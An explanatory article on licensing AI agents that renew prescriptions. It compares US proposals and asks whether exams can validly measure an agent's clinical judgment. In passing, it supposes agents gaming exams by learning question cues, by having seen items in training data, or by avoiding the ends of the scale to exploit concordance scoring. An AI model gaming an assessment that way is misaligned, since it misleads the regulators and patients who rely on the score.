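# Can licensing-style exams certify an AI agent's judgment?

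## What would it mean to license an AI agent by examination?

A professional licence is legal permission to do work that is forbidden to everyone else. Governments require licences where customers cannot easily judge the work beforehand and a mistake may be impossible to undo, which is why doctors, airline pilots and lawyers all need one. Nearly all of them must first pass a licensing exam, a standardized test with a pass mark. Since late 2025, several groups in American medicine have proposed some form of licence for AI systems that treat patients on their own. Two of the proposals include an exam, and one of those would use the exam that doctors take.

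### The parts of a licence

Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for health economics, lists many requirements for American clinicians besides exams. To get a licence, a clinician must earn a degree from an accredited school, pass the national board examinations and complete a period of supervised clinical training. The licence is valid only for certain tasks and settings, known as its scope of practice. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, for instance, work under collaboration or supervision agreements. Each hospital decides separately which procedures a clinician may perform there, reviews the results, and can suspend the privilege. State medical boards investigate complaints and can fine a clinician, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence, and a national data bank records the boards' actions. Injured patients can also sue.

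A licence also protects a title. A 2025 California law forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system to let it imply that it is a licensed health care provider (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The licensing board for the relevant profession handles violations.

These requirements catch different failings. An exam samples what candidates know, under the same conditions for everyone. During years of supervised training, senior doctors watch the candidate treat real patients, often while she is tired and short of time. A narrow scope of practice limits the damage a weak practitioner can do. Discipline and lawsuits come after the harm, but the prospect of them gives practitioners a reason to be careful beforehand. So when a new doctor first acts alone, the public is relying on more than her exam score, and several supervisors have already seen how she behaves when a case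 goes wrong. The mix varies by profession. A pilot must log flying hours and fly with an examiner as well as pass a written test. Most American states require a new lawyer to have a law degree, pass a bar exam and undergo a character review, but they don't require supervised practice.

### An agent that renews prescriptions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, often with tools, without a person approving each step. Suppose a clinic uses one to renew prescriptions. A woman asks for another 90 days of lisinopril, which she takes for high blood pressure. The agent opens her record, checks the date of her last visit and her latest blood tests, and sends the order to the pharmacy.

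Most requests are as routine as this one, and a checklist would settle them, along with some of the refusals. For example, if the record shows that the patient is pregnant, the agent must not renew the lisinopril, because it can harm a fetus.

Now suppose she adds to her request that she has felt light-headed on standing up for the past two weeks, but that the weather has been hot. No item on the list covers this. The cause may be the heat, a dose that has become too strong for her, or undiagnosed bleeding. Renewing the prescription regardless could hurt her, and refusing could leave her without a drug she needs. Passing every message of this kind to a doctor would be safe enough, but it would save the clinic very little work. Judgment here means choosing well where rules do not settle what to do, and it includes knowing when to stop, ask or hand over. In this case it probably means asking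 her a question or two and getting a doctor to look at the answers the same day.

How much depends on the agent's judgment depends in turn on how much it may do alone. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide clinical AI into five levels, which fit the renewal example fairly well:

- At A0, informational support, the software shows the doctor the patient's record and the guidance on the drug.
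- At A1, advisory support, it recommends renewing or refusing.
- At A2, human-confirmed execution, it prepares the order and a doctor releases it.
- At A3, bounded delegated action, it sends the order itself, within set limits.
- At A4, adaptive autonomous management, it would run the treatment over time and adjust it.

The levels apply to a particular task in a particular workflow, so the same software could be at A2 for one drug and A3 for another. The step from A2 to A3 raises the question of a licence. Up to A2, a doctor authorizes each order under their own licence. From A3 onward, no licensed person has looked at the case before the pharmacy receives the order. Liu and Liu add that their scheme classifies systems without showing that any of them is reliable, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right place to stop.

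Agents at A3 are no longer hypothetical: Utah has begun to let AI renew some prescriptions in a pilot programme.

### Two proposals with an exam

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves medical software as a medical device. Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra argue that this approach fits newer systems badly in "Software as a Medical Practitioner—Is It Time to License Artificial Intelligence?" (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, November 2025). According to Penn LDI's summary, device approval works best for a tool that one manufacturer builds for one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. A generative AI product has a much wider range of skills. One company may also build the underlying model, a second adapt it and a third add plug-ins, which makes it unclear which of them is responsible to the regulator.

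Bressman and colleagues look for an AI counterpart to each part of a clinician's licence. For the board examinations, they propose "AI national board examinations", a technical validation against competencies fixed in advance. For residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school, they propose a supervised pilot in nationally accredited "implementation centers". The licence would name the approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy, and a hospital's AI committee could set tighter limits. Each year the system would take an updated version of its benchmarks, and a board would review figures on its clinical performance. The board could put a system on probation, require a patch or revoke the licence, and a public database would list the models the board had disciplined.

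Their treatment of liability is the most original part. The supervising clinician and the institution are liable while a licence is restricted or the function is high-risk, and liability moves to the developer as autonomy grows. If something went wrong with the light-headed patient's care, who was liable would depend on the level at which the agent worked.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the approach in *JAMA* in April 2026 and specified a passing score. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of an AI model providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The model would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the exam series for physician licensure, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then enter supervised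 deployment, treating a set number of patients while human clinicians review its cases. After that, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting, which it must renew every one or two years.

The median is a stricter requirement than the one people face, since half of recent test-takers score below it and many of them still pass and go on to practise. A stricter requirement is arguably reasonable for an AI, which has not been through medical school and has no career to lose. But scoring at the median only shows how the AI ranks against human candidates, not how often it will make a dangerous mistake.

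The licence in Bergman's example is also rather modest. The agent might take a patient's history and recommend next steps, "but not prescribe without a clinician". Routine cases could end with its recommendation, and anything serious or out of scope would go to a human. Under such a licence, the renewal agent would stay at A2 for prescriptions, however well it did on the exam. Bergman wants agents to have some autonomy because he does not think AI that only speeds up existing clinicians can close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians.

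Both groups want a national body to run the system. Bressman and colleagues propose a federal digital licensing board. The FDA would still assess products before sale, and state medical boards would handle discipline. Bergman and colleagues ask Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight inside the Department of Health and Human Services. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certificates would bind the states. Bergman and colleagues would discourage states from certifying clinical competence themselves.

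### Two proposals without one

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) instead gives the decision to the states. It is a model bill, which legislators can copy and introduce. The institute, founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, published version 2.0 in August 2026 and version 2.1 on 25 September. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a physician's essay on the new version.

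The act creates a new type of health care provider, which is a company. Each new provider starts with a provisional licence, normally for two years. It can move to a full licence when its performance meets or exceeds that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. This resembles the standard courts apply in malpractice cases. It describes conduct without setting a numerical threshold, so under version 2.0 the head of the state's licensing division must turn it into published benchmarks. These "may include" clinically validated testing, error rates and real-world outcomes. The same official may administer examinations where law or rule authorizes them, but no clause requires a company to take one.

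Version 2.0 has specific rules for prescribing, which is the renewal agent's work. A company with a licence for supervised or full autonomy may issue prescriptions within its approved scope, except for controlled substances. During the provisional period, the state may cap the number of patients, limit the service to certain conditions, or require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions before human review ends. The company must carry malpractice insurance, appoint a physician as medical director and report on performance every year.

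Other clauses favor speed. The state has 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if an ethics board must review the research. If it misses the deadline, the company gets a temporary licence for up to 90 more days by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. A rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do needs a two-thirds vote of an advisory board appointed by the governor. The Cicero Institute defends these provisions as a way to bring AI inside the regulated system. It argues that patients already use consumer apps that nobody oversees, that rural hospitals are straining, and that a licensed provider at least has insurance and a regulator. That is a fair point about the status quo, but it does not settle what evidence should be required for a licence, and the act leaves most of that question to an official working to the same deadline.

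The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American physicians, published its own framework on 13 October 2026. Its governing principle, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." The principle is followed by four questions, which Vaidya (2026) summarizes in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* as which tasks an AI tool may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote restricts it to authorizing a system for a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". A page on the AMA's website is titled "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". Some members wanted the AMA to go further, and in 2026 they proposed a resolution calling for model legislation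 to stop the national federation of medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

| Proposal | What the licence covers | Evidence | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues, November 2025 | An AI system, for named functions and patients | "AI national board examinations", then a supervised pilot | A federal digital licensing board, with roles for the FDA and state boards | Subject to yearly retesting and review |
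| Bergman and colleagues, April 2026 | An AI system, for a defined scope in one setting | Median score or better on all three USMLE steps and any relevant specialty exams, then supervised deployment | A new federal office | One or two years, renewable |
| Cicero Institute, September 2026 | A company that provides care through AI | Performance at least equal to a "reasonably prudent" human provider; no compulsory exam | A state licensing official, with an advisory board | Two years provisional; state rules govern renewal of the full licence |
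| AMA, October 2026 | A defined clinical function of an AI system | Evidence beforehand and demonstrated performance afterwards | The AMA has no licensing power of its own | As long as performance holds up |

Only the first two proposals rely on an exam, and in both, the agent must pass it and then complete supervised work before it can be licensed. A test score might help a company meet the Cicero benchmarks or the AMA's principle, but the company could meet either with other evidence.

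Oddly, the exam in Bergman's version is much broader than the licence. A renewal agent would have to answer questions on childbirth and trauma before it could help refill blood-pressure tablets. This may be sensible, because a patient's message can touch on any part of medicine. But much of the score would come from matters outside the agent's job, while the decision to hand over a doubtful case, on which the patient's safety depends, might contribute little.

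### Who answers for the decision

The sharpest disagreement is about what happens after a mistake. Nonalgorithmic argues that a physician's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. Under the Cicero licence, software makes the decision, the company can be fined or lose its licence, and the medical director is not automatically liable. Version 2.0 of the act partly addresses this by requiring companies to keep a record of each software version's decision logic for two years, so that an auditor can replay a case. But it exempts components that the company cannot inspect, giving general-purpose large language models as an example. If the renewal agent runs on another firm's language model, the record will probably omit the part that weighed the remark about light-headedness.

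Nurses and physicians object to the act on broader grounds in *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from AFT, a union that represents health workers as well as teachers. They fear that it would weaken patient protections and erode the human relationships in care. The consumer group Public Citizen addresses prescription renewal directly and wants every renewal to remain attributable to a licensed clinician. Independent clinical evidence that AI can safely renew long-term medication "remains limited", according to its *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), sent in July. This last objection is the easiest to meet, at least in principle, since studies could supply the evidence. No exam result would satisfy the demand for a responsible clinician, because that demand concerns who bears the duty, not how well the software performs.

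That letter went to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which cannot license anyone itself but represents the 70 state boards that license and discipline American physicians. Delegates from all 70 boards adopted a first policy on AI in spring 2024 (FSMB, 2024). It treated AI as something a doctor uses, and its recommendations stressed human accountability. By May 2026 the FSMB was also considering AI that acts for itself, and it asked a new workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

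The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) released its recommendations in December. Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, reports that the FSMB wants doctor-level standards for AI tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. The recommendations have no force until individual state boards adopt them.

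## When does passing an exam count as evidence of judgment?

Bergman and colleagues would let an AI model start supervised work with patients once it reached the median score on the USMLE. Their plan assumes that the score is linked to how the model will treat patients. Testing specialists call the strength of such a link validity, meaning how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score and the decisions people base on it.

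Validity in this sense depends on what a licensing board takes an exam score to show and how it plans to use the score. The same USMLE score may be good evidence that a graduate knows which drugs harm a fetus, weak evidence that she listens to her patients, and almost no evidence that she can set a broken wrist. The board therefore has to specify both the interpretation and the use before it can judge whether the USMLE is valid.

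### From tests to interpretations

Psychologists once judged a test mainly by its correlation with an outcome measure, such as later grades or a supervisor's ratings. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) pointed out that this works only with a trustworthy outcome measure, which nobody had for a quality such as anxiety. Judgment, like anxiety, is what they called a construct, meaning an attribute that researchers suppose people have and expect to show up in test performance.

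Cronbach and Meehl illustrate evidence for a construct with an imagined test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. (Zero would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The tester then finds that scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two traits, only anxiety would produce this pattern. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relationships around a construct its nomological network.

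A test of the renewal agent's judgment would need its own set of related predictions. If the exam measures judgment, agents with higher scores should hand over more of the messages that would worry a physician, without also handing over more of the routine ones. Their scores should also hold steady when someone rewords the questions. An agent that only knew more pharmacology might keep its score on the reworded questions and still hand over the wrong cases.

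When a prediction of this kind fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory of the construct or the design of the study. The outcome measure may also be at fault. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their own sense of hot and cold, and later trusted them over that sense. A physician's opinion that the agent should have handed over a case is also fallible. Cronbach and Meehl nevertheless put the burden of proof on the test, and hold that nobody is justified in using it for final decisions until the evidence is in. Most later theory rests on their statement that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

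Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, built that remark into a general theory in a 1989 handbook chapter. He restated the theory in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treating evidence about a test's content and evidence about what it predicts as parts of a single judgment, which covers both what the scores mean and the actions people take based on them. The theory also covers the social consequences of testing. If a test excludes people because it demands something irrelevant, the harm counts against the test's validity, but if they really lack the skill, any harm is a matter for social policy. He also thought researchers must keep asking whether a score keeps its meaning in a new population, and AI agents are a very new one.

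Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that Messick's successors use "validity" for two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. Under this distinction, a board could agree that an exam measures drug knowledge very well and still refuse to accept a passing score as grounds for letting an agent prescribe.

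Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test, whatever evidence anyone has collected. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand. Correlations cannot establish validity in this sense, because two things may rise and fall together without either causing the other.

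A judgment exam could fail this standard because judgment may not be one attribute. Spotting a worrying detail and knowing when to ask for help could be separate skills. Even if judgment is one attribute, something else may produce the agent's right answers, such as a memory of similar questions. The standard is arguably too strict for a licensing board, which could make good use of a score that reliably predicted safe renewals even if no one knew why. But without knowing why, the board would have no reason to expect the correlation to disappear, as it may if the developer updates the model or the clinic starts serving sicker patients.

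### Four steps from an answer to a licence

Michael Kane, who has directed research for American bar examiners, offers boards a more practical method. He, Brian Clauser and Joanne Kane explain it in a chapter of the handbook *Testing in the Professions* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, eds., 2017). The board first writes out every inference between a candidate's answers and the final decision, with the assumptions behind each. It then tries to refute the weakest assumptions. If one inference fails, the whole interpretation fails, however good the evidence for the others. Stronger claims need more evidence, so a board has reason to keep its claims modest.

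Suppose a state writes an exam for renewal agents with 200 simulated patient messages. One comes from the woman on lisinopril who has felt light-headed for two weeks. The agent asks whether she has fainted or noticed black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding, and flags the case for a doctor that day.

*Scoring* turns that reply into a mark. This inference depends on a scoring key, and the evidence for a key is mostly expert opinion, in the form of agreement among physicians on what a good reply contains and among graders on what mark a given reply should get. The inference would fail if graders gave credit for a confident, well-organized reply that left out the question about bleeding.

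*Generalization* extends the result from these 200 messages to all the others the examiners might have written. This step relies on a sampling plan that covers the field and on reliability, which is the consistency of scores across different sets of questions. Kane reports in The Bar Examiner (2009) that the 200 multiple-choice questions of the American bar exam have a reliability of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The essays and practical tasks reach only about 0.7, and high-stakes decisions need at least 0.8. Scores on realistic tasks are less consistent because performance varies greatly between tasks, even when they look alike. In one study of medical students at the bedside, two observers who each watched the same student with a different patient agreed no more often than chance. An agent might likewise deal well with light-headedness on lisinopril and badly with a persistent cough, which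 the drug can also cause.

Reliability coefficients compare measurement error with the differences among candidates, so a board examining a single agent has nothing to compare the error with. It would do better to give the agent several versions of the exam and see how much the score varies.

*Extrapolation* goes from the exam to real work, and experts differ on how far it must reach. For Kane, Clauser and Kane, it ends at the candidate's command of the knowledge, skills and judgment that practice requires. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, extend it to real-world performance and consider it much harder to support than scoring or generalization. Exam bodies understand scoring and generalization well and can produce the evidence for them in-house. For an osteopathic licensing exam, for instance, *Establishing the Validity of Licensing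 Examination Scores* lists standardized delivery by computer, systematic construction of test forms and a defensible way of setting the standard, none of which requires observing doctors in practice.

In the clinic, the remark about light-headedness may be the last line of a long message about a change of address. The latest blood test may be missing from the record, and the patient may not answer the agent's question until the next day. Margolis and colleagues note that someone who knows the right thing to do on a multiple-choice test may not do it in practice. Extrapolating from the exam to the clinic would be well supported if doctors reviewed agents' real cases without knowing their exam scores and found fewer bad renewals among the agents that had scored well. The inference would fail if an agent that handed over such cases in the exam renewed the prescriptions in the clinic.

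In the *decision* step, the board uses a score to decide whether to grant a licence. The result depends on the pass mark and on how the exam combines its parts. Kane recommends adding the parts together, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in another, because a single total gives more consistent pass-fail decisions. This could be dangerous for the renewal agent. If 20 of the 200 messages call for a handover, an agent that renewed all 20 and handled everything else perfectly would score 90 percent. A separate pass mark for handovers would fix this. Kane warns against separate pass marks because a short section measures unreliably and fails good candidates by bad luck. But sections are short mainly because human candidates get tired and testing time is limited, and an agent can answer 2,000 handover questions in an afternoon.

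Retakes also make a pass decision less reliable. Margolis and colleagues cite research showing that false passes are more common among repeat candidates, since a weak candidate who keeps trying will eventually pass by luck. If an unfit agent has a 10 percent chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once in five. A developer can adjust an agent and resubmit it as often as the rules allow.

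### Too little and too much

Messick groups the problems a test can have under two headings. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out an important part of the quality it is supposed to measure. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something other than that quality raises or lowers the scores. *Validity, Competence, and the Bar Exam* (2017) alleges that the bar exam has both problems, because it licenses lawyers who do not know how to interview a client and makes applicants memorize hundreds of rules they will never use.

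A renewal exam would leave part of judgment untested if every question supplied all the relevant facts, because the agent would never need to notice that a blood test was missing or decide whether to wait a day for the result. The same would be true if each case ended with the agent's reply, because good judgment includes changing course if the patient's response calls for it.

Factors irrelevant to what an exam is meant to measure can make it harder or easier. Messick's example of undeserved difficulty is a test of subject knowledge with needlessly hard reading passages. An agent might similarly lose marks because it misread the exam's file format. His example of undeserved ease is a musician whose sight-reading test happens to use a piece she has already practised. For an AI model, the equivalent is an exam question that was in its training data.

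Exam questions also contain clues that real life does not. Exam writers rarely mention a symptom without a reason, so the word "light-headed" in a question strongly suggests that something is wrong. Real patients also mention symptoms that don't matter. An agent could learn to hand over every case with a stray symptom to a doctor and score very well, but in a clinic it would send doctors too many messages about minor complaints such as hay fever.

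Fixing one of these faults can make the other worse. Kane advises examiners to keep cases short and familiar, with few extraneous facts, so that scores reflect competence instead of skill at decoding questions. That is sensible for law graduates under time pressure, but a large part of the renewal agent's job is finding the one line that matters in a rambling message, and an exam with short, tidy cases would not test this. Kane allows irrelevant facts where sorting them is the purpose of the question, and most questions in a renewal exam would have to be of that kind.

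### What do licensing exams claim?

The bodies that run licensing exams generally deny trying to predict anything. They rely mainly on the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American research associations publish jointly. Under both the 2014 edition and the one before it, the case for a licensing exam rests mainly on its content. Experts work out what safe practice requires, and the exam samples those requirements. The purpose is to establish that a candidate has reached minimum competence now. Chad Buckendahl, in his chapter of Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's handbook, contrasts this with hiring tests, which employers use to pick the people likely to do best.

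The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes much of the bar exam that American states use, applies this approach to law. It surveys new lawyers about their work in a practice analysis, also called a job analysis. According to The Bar Examiner, it used the findings from the analysis it completed in 2019 to design the next version of the exam. Subject experts write and review the questions, and newly licensed lawyers try out the essays and practical tasks.

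Susan Case, then the NCBE's director of testing, explained in The Bar Examiner in November 2009 why the exam does not try to forecast success:

- Nobody has a fair, standardized measure of good lawyering that works across every kind of practice.
- People who fail never practise, so researchers cannot compare them with those who pass.
- A disappointing result would be hard to interpret, because the pass mark might be wrong and the questions fine.
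- Lawyers who know the law may still perform badly because they are disorganized, dishonest or drinking too much.

Critics reply that a licence makes sense only as a prediction of how lawyers will practise, rather than a record of what they knew on exam day. One argues in Above the Law's *The Future of the Bar Exam* (2019) that protecting the public is the only fair reason to restrict licences to people who pass. The public needs that protection from what lawyers do after the exam.

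The examiners' own account partly supports this. Case writes that incompetent lawyers would put clients at risk, and Kane that candidates with low scores will have substantial difficulty in practice. Both predictions are about people who fail, and the examiners decline to predict that people who pass will practise well. In their terms, the competence that the exam measures is necessary but not sufficient for good practice. That position is coherent, and probably correct about contract law. But nobody can check the predictions they do make, because people who fail never get a licence.

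Under American law, an employer whose hiring test produces different results by race or sex must show that the test is valid, but courts have held that this rule does not cover licensing tests (Howarth, 2020). There is little published evidence that licensing exams are valid, even by the examiners' own standards. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 73 papers on national exams for doctors and other clinicians. Only 24 contained any evidence of validity, and only four of those dealt with exam content.

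Some testing specialists, including Margolis, Buckendahl and their colleagues, now want a programme of research wherever an exam body makes claims about life outside the test, and a stronger programme where the stakes are higher. They want this even though they agree with Case that licensing bodies cannot obtain the gold standard, which they describe as proof that those who pass perform competently and those who fail do not.

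The bar exam can acceptably establish only present minimum competence because it is one of several checks on lawyers. Kane says explicitly that the character review deals with integrity, and law school with skills that take too long to test. Kane and Mroch also acknowledge in *Testing Basics* that the exam cannot assess everything a new lawyer needs. An AI agent has been through neither of the other checks. The only adequate reason to license it at level A3 is a belief that it will make acceptably few harmful decisions, and present minimum competence does not establish that forecast. In Bressman and Bergman's plans, supervised work would supply some of the missing evidence, so the exam would not have to support the forecast alone, but the licence would still depend on the whole forecast being justified.

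Case's objections to prediction are weaker for a narrow AI licence than for the bar. Law covers a vast range of work, but a prescription renewal has outcomes that a clinic can count, such as orders that a reviewing doctor would have stopped. Kane himself thinks that observing candidates at work is most useful for licences of limited scope. An agent that fails the exam can still provide data. It can work at level A2, where a doctor releases every order, and researchers can compare its recommendations with those of agents that passed. With results from agents across the full range of scores, they could also tell whether the exam is bad or only its pass mark is in the wrong place. The board must also review an agent for unreliable character, such as a habit of cutting corners, because no one else will.

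### Exams that try to test judgment

Test designers have known for decades that factual questions don't fully measure judgment, and they have tried several ways of testing it in standardized exams. Each method needs a scoring key, and the hard part is writing one for cases that rules do not settle.

*Situational judgment tests* come from hiring. The candidate reads about a problem at work and rates, ranks or chooses among possible responses. Researchers at Berkeley have developed such tests for lawyers, and for about a decade Britain used one to help allocate new doctors to their first posts. In the British test's ranking questions, candidates put five responses in order, and examiners compared that order with one experts had agreed on. A response in the same place as in the experts' order earned four marks, a response one place off earned three, and so on down to zero, so the maximum for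 each question was 20.

Suppose the experts in the case of the light-headed patient ranked "ask about bleeding and get a doctor to look today" first and "renew and suggest more water" last. Under that scheme, an agent that swapped those two but agreed with the experts about the three responses in between would still get 12 marks out of 20. Partial credit is fair to candidates who are nearly right, but it also gives a decent mark to an agent whose first choice is the worst one available.

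The wording of a test's instructions also affects what it measures. Michael McDaniel and colleagues (2007) compared tests that ask what a person *should* do with tests that ask what the candidate *would* do. Scores on the "should" tests were more closely related to general mental ability, while scores on the "would" tests were more closely related to personality. A licensing board cares about what an agent would do, but a written answer is only the agent's description of itself.

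*Script concordance tests*, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues introduced in medical education around 2000, are designed around disagreement among experts. The candidate reads a short, ambiguous case with a possible course of action, then receives a new fact and rates how it changes the appropriateness of that action on a five-point scale from −2 (much less appropriate) to +2 (much more appropriate). For the renewal agent, the action might be renewing at the same dose, and the new fact might be a recent blood pressure of 104 over 62.

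A panel of experts takes the test, and their answers set the scoring key. The credit for each answer is the number of panelists who gave it, divided by the number who gave the most popular answer. If nine of 15 physicians choose −1, three choose −2 and three choose 0, then −1 earns a full mark, −2 and 0 each earn a third of a mark, and the positive answers earn nothing.

This scoring treats a minority opinion as partly right. It may well be, but the three physicians who chose 0 may also have misread the case, and then candidates get credit for repeating their mistake. Matthew Lineberry, Clarence Kreiter and Georges Bordage (2013) found a more serious problem when they reanalyzed data from one such test. Panelists seldom choose the ends of the scale, so candidates could raise their scores by avoiding those answers, and someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the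 real candidates. An AI developer that trained an agent against this kind of scoring could easily end up with an agent that never commits to a firm judgment.

The *clinical judgment model* behind the American nursing exam, the NCLEX, divides judgment into six steps: recognize cues, analyze them, prioritize hypotheses, generate solutions, take action and evaluate outcomes. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing added it to the exam in April 2023. A case study unfolds over six questions, one for each step. On some questions, candidates lose a point for every wrong selection, with a floor of zero, so they cannot gain by ticking every box. On others, they earn credit only if both their conclusion and the reason for it are right.

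This design would show a board more than the other two about where the renewal agent goes wrong. An agent that overlooked the light-headedness would fail at the first step, and one that noticed it but blamed the weather would fail at the third. The drawback is that every question needs an answer that nursing experts can defend as correct. Margolis and colleagues find the early results from innovative questions encouraging, but say researchers still need to show that these questions work better than sophisticated multiple-choice questions.

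Experienced practitioners disagree about real cases, as Kane observes of lawyers. Exam developers usually drop any question on which the experts cannot agree. This makes scores more consistent, but it tends to remove the cases that call for judgment and keep those that a rule could almost settle. Keeping the disputed questions creates a different problem. If seven physicians would renew the lisinopril and seven would not, concordance scoring gives full marks for either answer, even though one of those answers may put the patient in hospital.

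A licensing exam might be more defensible if its answer key marked as wrong only the actions that every expert would refuse to take, instead of requiring the answer most of them prefer. Physicians who disagree about whether to halve the dose or stop the drug may still agree that nobody should renew it for 90 days without asking a question. Such an exam would test whether the agent stays within the range of reasonable practice, which is roughly the Cicero Institute's standard for a "reasonably prudent" provider. It could not show which reasonable answer is better for patients, because that requires data on patient outcomes.

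## Do medical licensing exams predict harm to patients?

For more than 20 years, Canadian and American researchers have matched doctors' exam scores with what later happened to their patients. Doctors who scored higher tend to receive fewer complaints, face less discipline and have slightly fewer patients die in hospital. Most of the differences are small, and many of the researchers work for the organizations that run the exams. The studies also don't show whether requiring doctors to pass an exam makes patients safer, which is much harder to establish.

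### Complaints about Canadian doctors

Canada added a clinical skills exam to its requirements for doctors in 1993. Each candidate worked through 20 cases with people trained to play patients, while a doctor watched and filled in a checklist. Three or four of the cases tested communication, such as talking with a terminally ill patient who refused treatment. Candidates also had to pass a written exam of knowledge and decision-making, usually at the end of medical school.

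*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed all 3,424 doctors who took the new exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. The outcome measure was complaints that the provincial regulator upheld after investigation. Over an average of 6.5 years in practice, the doctors received 1,116 complaints, of which regulators upheld 696. About one doctor in six had at least one upheld complaint.

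Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication in the exam had 1.17 more upheld complaints per 100 doctors a year, a rate 38 percent higher (relative risk 1.38). That gap in scores is roughly the distance between a doctor who beat 84 percent of the candidates and one who beat 16 percent. At the rates in the study, a doctor in the bottom quarter for communication could expect an upheld complaint about every 23 years, and a doctor in the top quarter about every 40.

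The written exam predicted complaints at least as well. One part had 36 to 40 "key feature" problems, which ask only about the decisions in a case where an error could hurt the patient. Graders considered wrong actions as well as omissions. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on this part had 51 percent more upheld complaints overall and 77 percent more about quality of care. The same difference in score on the roughly 450 multiple-choice questions went with 25 percent more upheld complaints overall, but had no clear link to complaints about quality of care. The multiple-choice scores were much more consistent, though, with a reliability of 0.91 against 0.64 for the key feature problems.

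That is encouraging for anyone who wants to test judgment. A renewal exam built the same way would leave out the routine refills and consist of messages like the one from the light-headed patient. However, the margins of error are wide, and the difference between the two kinds of question may not be real. Making the exam realistic was also not enough. The clinical skills exam also scored candidates on how they questioned and examined patients, and on how they diagnosed and managed the problem. Neither score was related to complaints, even complaints about quality of care. Tamblyn and colleagues suspect that those cases would predict complaints better if examiners built them around the steps where doctors tend to go wrong.

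Licensing is based on the assumption that most problems come from doctors below some minimum standard, so the researchers also looked for a score at which complaints jumped. They found none for communication, where complaints simply rose as scores fell. For the key feature problems, scored on a scale with an average of 500, complaints rose as scores fell from 600 to 450 and were flat outside that range. Neither pattern identifies a score at which a doctor becomes safe, so a board would have to justify its pass mark on other grounds.

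An upheld complaint is also a rather weak sign of harm. More than half of the upheld complaints concerned attitude or communication. None of the 696 led to the immediate loss of a licence, 71 led to counselling, retraining or discipline, and the rest ended in warnings. Complaint rates also depend on many things besides competence. Doctors in Ontario had more than twice the rate of doctors in Quebec, and men's rate was 64 percent higher than women's after adjustment for specialty and other factors, a bigger gap than the one for communication scores. Patients can complain only about what they notice, and a patient might think well of a doctor who renewed a drug that was slowly damaging her kidneys.

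A smaller study from Alberta had a similar result for the written exam but not for the clinical one. *Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians' Future Performance* (2024) covers 539 family doctors, 38 of whom had at least one complaint that the regulator did not dismiss. Each point lower on the written exam was associated with 0.6 percent higher odds of such a complaint. The paper gives this as 60 percent for a gap of 100 points, or one standard deviation, although 0.6 percent compounded a hundred times is about 80 percent. Scores on the clinical skills exam did not predict these complaints. The results are weaker than the "compelling evidence" the paper claims, because only 38 doctors had such complaints, the model had eight predictors, and the test of significance was looser than usual.

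### How doctors treat their patients

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying the care doctors give. *Association between licensure examination scores and practice in primary care* (Tamblyn et al., 2002) found that, years after the exam, family doctors in Quebec with higher scores sent more women for mammograms and referred more patients to specialists.

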